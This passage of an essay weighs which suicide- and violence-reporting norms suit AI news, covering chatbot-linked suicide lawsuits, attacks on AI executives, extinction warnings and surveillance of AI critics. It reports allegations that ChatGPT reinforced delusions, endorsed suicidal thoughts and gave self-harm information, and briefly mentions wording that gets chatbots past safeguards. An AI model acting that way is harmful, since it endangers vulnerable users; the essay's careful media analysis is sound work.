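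We can't draw this distinction from figures like Chapman University's. About as many Americans feared AI replacing workers as feared air pollution (48.3%) or a collapse of the electrical grid (47.1%), and far more feared corrupt officials (69.1%). Most people with these fears presumably go to work and sleep normally. The Lowy Institute describes growing anxiety and alienation about technological change, but anxiety about a real problem can be reasonable and can lead people to join a campaign. To find out whether coverage causes despair, researchers would have to ask about hopelessness, sleep and suicidal thoughts, and include people who were already struggling.

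### Would lawful routes help, as stories of coping do?

Stories of people who got through a suicidal crisis show readers that there are alternatives to suicide. An article about AI catastrophe could similarly describe what people can lawfully do about the danger. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, this should reduce support for violence without weakening the warning.

Reporters can cite real examples of political responses to concerns about AI. The National mentions a data centre moratorium in New York, which Veilleux-Lepage thinks helps close the gap between the people who cause harm and the people who answer for it. Abrams counted fourteen states considering moratoriums in June 2026 and noted a bipartisan House bill on AI regulation. Lubrano, speaking at the same event as Veilleux-Lepage, said listening to people's concerns could reduce extremism.

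However, the comparison with suicide coverage is weaker than it looks. The benefit in the Papageno trials came from personal stories of recovery. Naming a bill at the end of an article is more like adding a helpline number, which nobody has shown to have the same effect. A closer equivalent would be a story about someone who was terrified of AI, took part in a campaign or a public hearing, and found life bearable again.

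A person can also recover from a crisis without changing the world around them, but a campaign against dangerous AI may fail. Readers who have been told that a law will protect them could feel more helpless if legislators reject it. An article that promised easy solutions would be inaccurate, and many readers would probably doubt it. Abrams cites surveys in which only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

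Hope might work in ways that don't depend on politics. Dolan reports a study suggesting that simple exercises in finding everyday meaning could reduce violent extremist intentions. Such exercises would fit the Papageno trials better than a list of bills does, since the exercises and the trials both concern how a person copes rather than whether the problem has gone away.

Reporters have a good reason to cover lawful responses to AI risk even if doing so turns out not to reduce violence. A reporter who writes that AI may kill everyone but omits the bills, lawsuits and safety research aimed at preventing it leaves out part of the story. Reporters can include these efforts, and describe their chances honestly, without campaigning for them.

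## Which reporting norms carry over to AI stories, and how they could be tested

Existing guidelines for reporting on suicide also apply to suicides linked to chatbots, so journalists covering these deaths can start from them. Journalists covering attacks on AI companies or warnings of extinction have to borrow norms from coverage of other subjects, and the evidence for those norms is usually weaker.

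### Deaths linked to chatbots

In February 2026 a California court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

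Transcripts are the main evidence of what a chatbot wrote, so reporters can't ignore them. But a transcript may contain a suicide method, a farewell message and the person's reasons for wanting to die. In its *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), the British charity Samaritans advises against publishing methods, suicide notes "or similar messages", and speculation about what triggered a death. The guidelines don't mention chatbots, so editors have to decide whether a conversation with one is a similar message. It often will be, since people may tell a chatbot what others would write in a note.

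The advice on causes is harder to follow. RTDNA's *Reporting on Suicide* (2025), written for American broadcast journalists, advises them to avoid any theory or information that suggests a reason for a suicide. Taken literally, this would rule out every story about a wrongful-death lawsuit, because such a lawsuit alleges a reason for the death. RTDNA presumably doesn't intend that, since it also warns that too little coverage can stop communities from recognising a problem. The University of Hong Kong's suicide research centre has a more useful test, which is to report a suicide only when there is a clear public interest, according to RTHK's *Suicide reporting guidelines expanded for social media* (2026). A death linked to a product that millions of people use would normally meet that test.

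Reporters have often failed to follow even the simplest advice. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 news articles about 36 cases, published between September 2025 and January 2026. Only 18 articles (25%) gave details of crisis services, and 29 (41%) had alarmist headlines. Four mentioned a possible explanation other than the chatbot, while 57 did not. Some articles were about psychosis or a hospital stay, where readers might not expect a helpline number. Still, *New online tool helps journalists report on suicide ethically* describes a British study in which 60% of ordinary suicide stories had no helpline information, so the omission isn't unique to AI stories.

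Two articles show how much coverage of the lawsuits can vary. Landymore's *Public Horrified as OpenAI Pushes "Child After Child Into the Grave"* (2026) describes how a woman died and quotes chatbot messages that romanticised death, under a picture of a grim reaper. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) opens with a helpline number and describes a 15-year-old's conversations by their philosophical theme, leaving out dangerous details. But it also opens with his paintings, including words he wrote on one of them, which could still put a vulnerable reader at risk by helping them identify with him.

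### Causes, fault and the transcripts

The law professor Jess Miers thinks coverage concentrates on chatbot conversations and neglects earlier warning signs. Miers (2026) notes in the Techdirt article *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* that people in the current lawsuits showed such signs before they used a chatbot. She also criticises the comedian John Oliver for dwelling on suicide methods and presenting chatbots as the cause of several deaths.

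OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend itself against the Raine family of California, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide. The company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The guideline against single-cause explanations helps the defendant here, but a company can still be at fault for one of several causes of a death. A hospital that gives a seriously ill patient the wrong drug can't excuse itself by pointing to the illness. OpenAI's evidence for the earlier suicidal thoughts was what the boy had told ChatGPT, which raises the question of what ChatGPT should have done once he had disclosed them.

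Each side in a lawsuit has reasons to quote the chats selectively. In a statement copied by the AI Incident Database, OpenAI said the family's complaint used portions of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI (2025) says it gave the court the transcripts under seal and the family then chose to keep only part of them sealed. A few quoted messages can mislead in either direction, so reporters should read everything the court releases, though they don't have to publish any of it.

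British reporters already work this way at inquests. A coroner may need to hear exactly how someone died, but IPSO's *Reporting on suicide inquests* explains that the Editors' Code forbids newspapers to publish excessive detail about the method of suicide. Information can be unsafe to print even if it came out in a public hearing, and the same reasoning applies to a transcript in a court file.

A news report on the Raine case could read:

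> The parents of a 16-year-old boy in California allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and often failed to direct him to help. OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages in the conversations as related to self-harm. The company denies causing his death. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988.

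The passage includes the allegation, some of the evidence and the company's reply, but no suicide method or quoted conversation. The figure of 377 comes from Fortune (2025), which also reported that the boy mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times. The chatbot's count doesn't separate harmful messages from helpful ones, since a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide. It would be more useful to find out what OpenAI did after its systems identified the 377 messages. Reporters can investigate that without publishing anything that would help a reader attempt suicide.

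Readers of this version can't judge how dangerous the chatbot's answers were. A newspaper could partly make up for this by asking an independent suicide-prevention specialist to read the full exchange and say whether the answers were vague, easy to find elsewhere or specific enough to increase the danger. Reporters can also quote harmless parts that show what the chatbot meant to someone. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), for example, describes a woman who used ChatGPT for recipes and job applications and also told it to act as her therapist.

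### Eight norms for AI stories

The table grades the evidence for eight norms. Evidence is direct if researchers studied the same kind of act as the one in the story, and by analogy if they studied a different kind. It is absent if nobody seems to have shown that following the norm reduces harm or that ignoring it increases harm. The grades describe where the evidence comes from, so even direct evidence can be weak.

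| Norm | Mechanism | Evidence | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out home addresses and security details | Instruction in a method | Absent | Almost nothing, unless the property or the security is the story |
| Leave out instructions | Instruction in a method | Direct for suicide, by analogy for attacks | Some ability to judge how badly a safeguard failed |
| Limit the attacker's name and picture | Promise of fame, imitation | By analogy | Little if the name appears once, more if it never appears |
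| Paraphrase manifestos | Promise of fame, belief that the act is justified | By analogy, from individual cases | The chance to check the reporter's summary |
| Avoid single-cause explanations | Imitation, belief that the act is justified | Absent | Nothing, unless editors also drop a company's part in a death |
| Avoid heroic or inevitable framing | Imitation, impression that the act is normal, belief that it is justified | By analogy | No facts |
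| Give forecasts with their uncertainty and dissent | Belief that the act is justified | Absent | A shorter, simpler story |
| Include help or lawful routes to action | Belief that the act is justified | Direct for stories of recovery from suicidal crises, absent for helplines and lawful routes | A little space |

**Home addresses and security details.** No study appears to have tested whether printing an address leads to attacks. The closest evidence comes from the British coastal location, where coverage had no stronger link with suicides when headlines named the method or the place. But readers lose little when addresses and security details are left out, so editors don't need much evidence to omit them. If an executive has bought a house with company money, a reporter can give the price and the city without the address. If a company has failed to protect its staff, a reporter can cover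 the failure without describing a security gap that is still open.

**Instructions.** The evidence for leaving instructions out of suicide coverage is the 30% rise in deaths by a celebrity's reported method, which doesn't isolate the effect of describing the method. For attacks, the evidence is that some prisoners said they had copied techniques. AI stories can contain another kind of instruction, the wording that gets a chatbot past its safeguards. A reporter can send that wording to the company and to independent researchers, then publish only that it worked and how long the company took to fix the problem.

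**The attacker's name and picture.** Lankford and Madfis describe three American attacks in less than five months of 2015 in which the second and third attackers had each cited the one before. Some attackers clearly pay attention to famous predecessors, but there have been too few attacks on AI figures to tell whether the people who commit them do too. Naming the accused once, after prosecutors have filed charges, is a reasonable compromise because it lets the public follow the case.

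The evidence for paraphrasing manifestos rather than publishing them comes from a few cases in which attackers copied or cited earlier ones. The main drawback of paraphrasing is that readers have to trust the reporter's summary. "He opposed AI" could describe someone who feared extinction, lost a job or objected to a data centre. A good paraphrase makes clear which of these is meant, and quotes a few words if the meaning is disputed.

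**Single-cause explanations.** Single-cause explanations have not been reliably linked to deaths, so the better argument for avoiding them is accuracy. Reporters almost always know too little to blame an attack entirely on a magazine article, a protest movement or a mental illness. Mentioning several causes should not stop them from saying which ones somebody could have prevented.

**Heroic or inevitable framing.** Stack's finding that people seem to imitate the suicides of admired celebrities more than those of villains gives some support to the norm against this framing. Samaritans advises journalists never to suggest that a suicide was inevitable, or to present it as an understandable response to adversity. Calling an attack the inevitable result of a company's behaviour is the same mistake. Journalists can still report that some people admire an attacker. The grievance behind an attack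 may also be real and worth investigating, but journalists should explain it without implying that it left the attacker no choice.

**Uncertainty and dissent.** Nobody seems to have tested whether a forecast of AI catastrophe does less harm when it is reported with a range of expert opinion. Readers need that range anyway to decide how seriously to take the forecast. Giving a rare opinion the same space as a common one can mislead readers, so the story should also say roughly how many experts hold each view.

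**Help and lawful routes.** Helpline numbers lack the trial evidence that recovery stories have, but they take one line and could help a reader who is in danger. According to RTHK, the Hong Kong centre recommends putting them in the body of a story, where readers are presumably more likely to see them. Lawful ways to respond to a warning about AI are part of the story itself.

### Applying the norms to three stories

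The next table applies the norms to three stories: breaking news of an attack on an executive's house, a scientist's warning of extinction, and an investigation into a chief executive's honesty.

| Norm | Attack | Extinction warning | Investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and security | Name the city, and leave out the street and pictures of the house | No change | No change, unless a house is part of the story |
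| Instructions | Write "firebomb" without explaining how to make one | Describe a danger without a recipe for it | No change |
| Name and picture | Name the accused once after charges, without a portrait | No change | No change |
| Manifesto | Summarise the alleged motive | No change | No change |
| Single cause | Don't blame an article, a movement or an illness without evidence | No change | No change |
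| Heroic or inevitable framing | Don't call the attack inevitable or part of a wave | Don't write that nobody can stop AI unless that is the scientist's view, and then attribute it | No change |
| Uncertainty and dissent | Say what police have not established | Give the probability, the period, the conditions and the disagreement | No change |
| Help or lawful routes | Usually unnecessary | Report what might reduce the risk | No change |

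The norms affect the attack story most. In an early version, the reporter could write that someone threw a firebomb at an AI executive's house in San Francisco, nobody was hurt, and police had arrested a man but had not announced a motive. If there is gunfire nearby two days later, the reporter should describe it as a separate incident until there is evidence of a connection. These choices leave out very little that readers need, and describing the gunfire separately makes the story more accurate.

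Stories about the extinction warning need more context and should leave less out. Suppose a scientist thinks that superhuman AI built with today's methods would have a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that there is a 30% chance of someone building it that way within 20 years. The risk from that route over 20 years is then 27%, so a headline announcing a 90% chance of extinction would be wrong. The story should still include the 90%, because it is the scientist's main reason for wanting to stop the technology. The reporter should give both numbers, explain who disagrees with which of them and ask what governments could do. The reporter can do all this without softening the scientist's conclusion.

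Seven of the eight norms would not change the investigation of the chief executive, and the other would remove only a street address. The executive is not an attacker, so the reason for limiting an attacker's name doesn't apply, and an investigation that didn't name its subject would be pointless. Internal messages that contradict the executive's public statements aren't a manifesto, so reporters should quote them as fully as the evidence requires. Reporters also need to include the executive's reply and any conflicting testimony, which is long-standing practice in good investigative reporting.

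Such an article might make some readers very angry, but the norms give no reason to weaken its findings because of that. They concern details that could help or encourage an attacker, and evidence of dishonesty neither describes a method of attack nor celebrates anyone's violence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, made a similar judgement in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* about the *New Yorker* article that Altman called incendiary. He wrote that the article was fair and accurate as far as he could tell, and that if it was incendiary, "the facts are incendiary".

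### Newsroom guidance and proposed speech rules

Newsroom guidance specific to these AI stories seems scarce. The Association of Health Care Journalists held a session in September 2025 on responsible reporting about chatbots and mental health (AHCJ, *AI chatbots and mental health*, 2025). Otherwise, editors mostly have to adapt guidelines on suicide or mass shootings. After the April attacks, commentators proposed rules for everyone who talks about AI rather than for reporters.

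Mowshowitz wanted people to stop calling those who build AI "murderers" or "evil", even if they believed the words were accurate. He also objected to people saying that AI companies had "brought this on themselves", asking "what did you expect", or calling violence the inevitable result of failing to stop the companies. But he defended people giving a probability of extinction, calling advanced AI a "weapon of mass destruction", and saying that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will die. He distinguished a claim about what an action would cause from a moral accusation against the people doing it.

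These are manner norms, and some closely resemble newsroom guidance. The rule against saying that companies brought an attack on themselves has the same aim as Samaritans' advice not to present suicide as an understandable response to adversity. Reporters would lose little by following this rule in their own words. News reports normally call someone a murderer only after a conviction, and Mowshowitz also allows the word in that case. Reporters may still need to quote a politician or protester who uses such words, because the accusation can be news.

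The rules restrict opinion writers more, since a columnist who sincerely believes that a company is acting immorally needs a way to argue it. One reader of the newsletter also questioned the distinction between cause and blame, pointing out that drunk drivers go to prison for foreseeable deaths they didn't intend. Someone who accepts that executives are knowingly risking everyone's life may conclude that they are evil even if no one uses the word. The phrase "weapon of mass destruction", which Mowshowitz allows, might do as much as "evil" to make force seem justified. He offers no evidence about which words lead to violence, so his list is best treated as hypotheses.

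Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Shoshana Weissmann, who wrote after the firebombing that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and that this had to stop. Her proposal is a subject norm, because it rules out the idea however it is worded. It would remove the scientist's warning altogether, whereas Mowshowitz's rules would keep its numbers, reasoning and conclusion.

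Mowshowitz also thinks people should have very strong evidence before claiming that someone doesn't believe what they are saying. A reporter investigating someone's honesty can meet this sensible standard with documents and several witnesses. It would restrict a commentator who assumed that an executive's warnings about AI were marketing.

Newsroom norms may not matter much if social media users ignore them. RTHK reports that the Hong Kong centre expanded its recommendations in 2026 to cover users and platforms as well as journalists. This expansion is the closest precedent for asking the public to follow reporting norms, but it concerns how people share news of a suicide. It does not support telling people which opinions about AI they may express.

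### Why attacks are too rare to serve as the test

The most obvious way to test these norms is to see whether attacks become less common after newsrooms adopt them. Suppose there were four attacks a year on AI figures and companies, and the norms reduced this to three. If attacks happen independently, the number of years of data needed on each side of the change is approximately:

years = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (4 + 3) ÷ (4 − 3)² = 7.84 × 7 ÷ 1 ≈ 55

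The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The 4 + 3 represents random variation, because the variance of a yearly count equals its average when rare events happen independently. The denominator is the square of the difference researchers are trying to detect.

If newsrooms adopted the norms at the start of 2027, researchers would need records going back to 1972 and would not have an answer until the end of 2081. Even if the norms halved the number of attacks, from four a year to two, researchers would need about 12 years of records from before the change and 12 from after it. Over such a period, public opinion, security and AI would change, and any of them could affect the number of attacks more than newspapers do.

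The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that one attack never leads to another. If attacks were as contagious as Towers and colleagues estimated for mass killings, with each leading to about 0.3 more, they would cluster and the yearly counts would vary more. In a standard contagion model, this multiplies the variance over long periods by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3)², or about 2, so researchers would need about 112 years on each side to detect the norms' effect.

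By the same arithmetic, a quiet year after newsrooms adopt the norms would be almost no evidence that the norms work. If the average stayed at four attacks a year, about one year in eleven would have one attack or none by chance.

### Testing whether reporting changes

Researchers can find out much sooner whether journalists follow the norms. Of the articles that Chung and colleagues studied, 25% gave crisis resources. If articles were independent, researchers would need only about 55 from before the change and 55 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%.

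Reporting might improve even without training, so a better design would recruit about 20 newsrooms and randomly choose half to receive training first. Coders who didn't know which newsrooms had been trained would then score articles from both halves. Articles from the same newsroom tend to resemble each other, so this design needs a larger sample. If each newsroom contributed ten articles and the correlation between them was 0.1, researchers would need about 105 articles in each half.

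They would also need a consistent way to score articles. Scotti Requena and colleagues point out that two validated scales for suicide reporting exist, but none of the 15 studies in their meta-analysis reported using them. Researchers could use these scales for chatbot deaths with a few additions, such as whether an article reproduces a dangerous exchange. The scales would need more changes for stories about attacks. *Media portrayals of assisted suicide before, during, and after legalization changes* set a precedent by applying suicide guidelines to Austrian coverage of a different subject. It found the guidelines helpful but concluded that some of the categories needed adapting.

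Software could reduce the work of scoring. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* describes using language models to check articles against the WHO guidelines. Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026), in *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage of Suicide*, tested a system that scores and rewrites articles. Its scores for 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French agreed well with human experts' scores. After it rewrote the articles, their average adherence to the guidelines rose from about 45% to about 85%, and a new set of human raters confirmed the improvement.

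Levi-Belz and Elyoseph do not report whether the rewritten articles kept all the important facts. This matters for AI stories because an article could get an excellent safety score without mentioning what the company did. Researchers should also score every article for accountability. For a chatbot lawsuit, coders could check whether the article states what the company allegedly did, what evidence supports the allegation, how the company replied and what has happened in court. Researchers should count training as a failure if it raises the safety score but lowers the accountability score.

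### Testing the effect on readers

A randomised experiment could measure what readers lose when an editor follows the norms. Researchers would take a real story about a chatbot lawsuit, prepare a second version without the quoted exchanges, and randomly assign each reader one version. Neither version would contain a method. Readers would then explain what the company allegedly did wrong and say how serious they thought it was.

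Suppose 80% of people who read the original explain the allegation correctly, and researchers are willing to accept a drop of up to five percentage points among readers of the edited version. If the two versions are equally informative, the researchers would need about 1,000 readers of each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger drop. That experiment would be large but affordable. If it ruled out a larger drop, journalists would have less reason to fear that the norms protect companies.

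For attacks, an experiment could test whether an attacker still appeals to readers as a role model when a report leaves out his name but tells his life story in detail. Researchers could write four reports of an invented attack that include the attacker's name and picture, his life story, both or neither. A week after people read them, researchers could ask whether they remembered the attacker, how famous they thought he was and how much they identified with him. If the life story increased identification and the name and picture did not affect it, newsrooms trying to reduce identification would do better to leave out the life story than only the name.

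Mowshowitz's distinction between cause and blame is just as easy to test. One group would read an article saying that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and another would read the same article with an added sentence calling the people who build it mass murderers. Researchers could ask readers how much they sympathised with an invented attacker. With about 1,600 people in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. A third group would read about AI without any mention of extinction, to show whether the warning itself increased sympathy. Without that group, researchers could find that the milder article produced less sympathy and mistake this for evidence that the warning was harmless.

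These experiments would measure memory, sympathy and understanding, which are only indirectly related to violence. For suicide, researchers can test stories of recovery and safer ways of describing a lawsuit, with support available for anyone who becomes distressed. Evidence about the danger of publishing suicide methods will still have to come from population data.

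## Would such norms silence legitimate criticism?

A newsroom could follow all eight norms and still publish every finding of an investigation into a chief executive. But others could use the norms against the newsroom. A company's lawyer might tell an editor that an accurate article puts the chief executive in danger, and cite the newsroom's own guideline against making violence seem justified. The editor might then change "ignored three warnings" to "faced questions about safety" without readers knowing. Officials could use the same reasoning to treat campaigners who warn of extinction as partly to blame for attacks on AI companies.

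The best reply is that norms about how a story is reported take away very little that a critic needs. Mowshowitz, who thought the press had reacted more irresponsibly than anyone to the April attacks, was objecting to a San Francisco Standard story about the gunfire near Altman's home. According to a post he quoted, the story included the address and a photograph of the house. The Standard could have left out both and still investigated Altman as aggressively as it liked. Critics also benefit from such norms, because people threaten them too. Gary Marcus, a well-known AI sceptic whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that an investor had called for violence against him.

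This reply holds only if people who ask for restraint want to change just how a story is reported, but after the April attacks some of them asked for more than that.

### The calls for calm

Altman's request to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" was fairly mild. Feiner reports in *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* that Altman wrote in the same blog post that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern and was "quite valid". But he didn't say which rhetoric he meant. It could have been insults, forecasts of extinction or reporting on his honesty. Since he had just complained about the *New Yorker*, readers could easily assume he meant the reporting.

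Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told the San Francisco Standard a few days later that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". In *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026), Lehane described one group that expects everyone to live in beachside homes and "another extreme", the "doomers", who he said have a dark view of humanity. He wanted the industry to explain why AI would be good for people.

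Jason Wolfe, a colleague of Lehane's who works on alignment (the effort to make AI models reflect human needs and values) at OpenAI, objected. He wrote on X that it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together as 'doomers'" and to suggest that they shouldn't express their concerns, according to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement*. After reading Lehane's full remarks, Wolfe revised his view. He wrote that Lehane had clearly said OpenAI should be honest about AI's benefits and that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions.

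Wolfe had an obvious reason to make peace with a senior colleague, and OpenAI pointed CNN to his second post, but the longer quotations partly support him. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* reported that Lehane "divides the world into two groups", while the version in Angelo's article allows for people between two extremes. Reporters covering a call for calm should therefore quote enough of it to show what the speaker wants people to stop saying. Wolfe revised his account of what Lehane had said, but he didn't withdraw the principle that lumping critics together is harmful.

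Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, went much further than Lehane. He wrote that doomers "need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. He called the attack the logical outcome of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The title is also the book's conclusion, so they couldn't satisfy him by choosing gentler words. San Francisco's district attorney, whose office is prosecuting the accused, criticised the "often incendiary rhetoric" used about AI.

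Neither official proposed to punish anyone for speaking. But incitement is a crime, and the word "incite" sounds more threatening from a government official than from a columnist. Krishnan's post is good evidence that powerful people will describe a warning as incitement even when it contains no call for violence.

### Who taught the public to fear AI?

Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, thought Altman's request was odd coming from him. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newton argued that the public's dislike of AI "was not invented by journalists" and that the people building the technology had helped create it. He disclosed that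 his fiancé works at Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI.

Newton shows that executives gave these warnings for years, but not how much the warnings changed public opinion. The polls he cites measure what people think, not where they got their views. Nolan (2026), in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*, also partly blames the companies' messages, but describes other causes. In a Gallup poll, the share of Gen Z who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31% in a year, which Gallup attributed to fears about entry-level jobs. Local opposition blocked or delayed 20 data centre projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025, and residents can worry about their electricity bills even if they have never heard an executive talk about extinction.

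Newton's argument also has a logical limit. If a warning makes violence more likely, it does so regardless of who said it first. His argument is much stronger against restraint that applies only to critics. A rule against saying that AI might end humanity would have applied to Altman's 2015 post and the 2023 statement, and journalists shouldn't accept such a rule for critics when executives would never have accepted it for themselves.

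Newton also doubted OpenAI's commitment to the democratic process that Altman recommended. The company had lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker EU AI Act. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) makes a similar point about OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political committee that opposes AI regulation. Wright sees no reason to blame the attack on warnings of extinction rather than on the perception that rich people are denying those warnings a fair hearing. No evidence from the accused man's own decisions supports either explanation, so reporters shouldn't choose between them.

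### PauseAI and Stop AI

The man accused of the firebombing had only a slight connection to PauseAI. He posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years, or roughly one every three weeks. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he took part in no events or campaigns. The group also disclosed that a moderator began deleting his messages after the attack but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them.

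Some commentators called him a PauseAI activist anyway. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) included the group's denial in an update, but its headline treated the accused man's guilt as fact. A Fortune headline (2026) called him an "AI doomer", a label Lehane and Krishnan also applied to people who had broken no law. CNN's headline about a "dark underbelly" also applied to a whole movement, although Duffy included replies from mainstream safety groups and reported that they had quickly distanced themselves from the attack.

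*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) covers both groups in one article. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman she had been travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when reporters began asking about the attack. She felt "really smeared". Stop AI had a more serious history. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after callers told police that a Stop AI co-founder had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI says it removed both co-founders that year and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

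Reporters were right to cover that history, and a norm against mentioning campaign groups after an attack would have suppressed it. It would also have kept readers from learning how little PauseAI had to do with the accused. A fair report could put the facts like this:

PauseAI says the accused posted on its public server but had no role in the group. In November, callers told police that a co-founder of a different organisation, Stop AI, had threatened OpenAI staff. Stop AI says it has since removed him.

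This version avoids guilt by association without protecting either organisation from scrutiny. People who criticise the campaigners need the same freedom. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even without calls for violence, though she accepted that Elmore never advocated any. The co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks it is wrong to blame the safety community. But he told reporters that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a reason to take extreme action, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Journalists should report these causal claims and say how weak the evidence for them is.

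### Treating concern as a security threat

Lubrano warns that governments and companies could make extremism worse by treating peaceful concern about AI as a security problem. People who fear unemployment or extinction would then have a reason to believe the radicals who say that nobody will listen. The Lowy Institute compares them to the Luddites, English textile workers of the 19th century who first asked for negotiations and regulation. Some started breaking machines only after those efforts repeatedly failed.

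One historical case can't show how often this happens, since most movements that governments ignore don't become violent. But Lubrano's view fits the UC Davis finding that support for violence was more likely to rise among people who had given up on politics. PauseAI also argues that without peaceful groups, frightened people would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. The group has an interest in believing this, and the April case gives the claim little support. A PauseAI moderator warned the accused about one message, and Stop AI told him that talking about violence would get him banned, but neither exchange prevented the alleged attack.

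Police were already watching critics of AI before April. In December 2025, an intelligence centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department issued a bulletin warning that violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) report in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* that the bulletin listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. It quoted someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also included a Facebook meme and references to the science fiction novel *Dune*. The centre admitted it had no specific information about planned attacks in the area.

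WIRED's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* draws on more than 1,000 pages of similar unpublished reports from federal agencies and local intelligence centres. Critics quoted in Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* objected that some of the behaviour these agencies called suspicious, such as taking photographs or attending demonstrations, is normal in lawful protest.

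Other accounts of pressure on critics are less certain. Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, connects a Justice Department warning about foreign influence to President Trump's claims that China was behind opposition to AI. The warning didn't identify any specific protests, so the connection is Klippenstein's inference. Industry groups also want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. In *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, Boguslaw (2026) cites unnamed sources who say this would largely serve to increase surveillance of critics. Supporters say AI needs the same protection because so many essential services now depend on it.

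No reporting guideline led to any of this surveillance. But the Philadelphia bulletin cited news reports as well as social media posts, so careless journalism can end up in police files. A headline that presents a lawful protest as part of a wave of violence might affect how officers treat the next protest.

### Incitement and foreseeable misuse

Incitement has a narrow meaning in American law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. A speaker who tells an angry crowd outside an executive's house to burn it down immediately could meet this test. An accurate investigation of the executive doesn't advocate a crime, so it isn't incitement.

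The same is true of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, even if its authors can foresee that one reader in a million might react with violence. The podcast remark attributed to the accused, about killing chief executives, comes closer to incitement because it apparently suggested violence. However, it came months before the firebombing, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) that advocating illegal action at an indefinite future time isn't incitement.

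British law restricts more speech than American law. The Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that readers are likely to understand as directly or indirectly encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends to encourage it or is reckless about doing so. Praise for a past attack can count as encouragement if readers could infer that they should copy it. Prosecutors don't have to show that violence was imminent or that the statement encouraged anyone. A columnist who called the firebombing heroic and hoped for more could therefore face prosecution in Britain but almost certainly not in the United States.

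Under the British Act, people who didn't intend to encourage terrorism have a defence if it was clear that the statement didn't express their views or have their endorsement. This should protect a reporter who quotes a manifesto to explain a motive. Neither country's law makes it incitement to report an executive's misconduct truthfully just because a violent person might read the article.

Journalists also have moral responsibilities that the law doesn't enforce. Wright argues that writers aren't morally responsible for violence they neither supported nor meant to encourage, although people can fairly debate whether certain words make it more likely. This is too lenient on editors in some cases. An editor who prints the address of a house that someone has just attacked can see the danger and could leave the address out without readers losing anything. A finding of misconduct might be just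 as likely to enrage a violent reader, but everyone else needs to know about it. Editors therefore have to consider both how foreseeable the harm is and what the public would lose if they left the information out.

### How a voluntary norm can chill speech

The penalties in Guyana's law on suicide reporting can frighten editors, and the prospect of blame can have a similar effect. An editor who publishes a harsh, accurate article may face public anger if an attack follows, but weakening the article carries very little risk because readers won't know what was left out.

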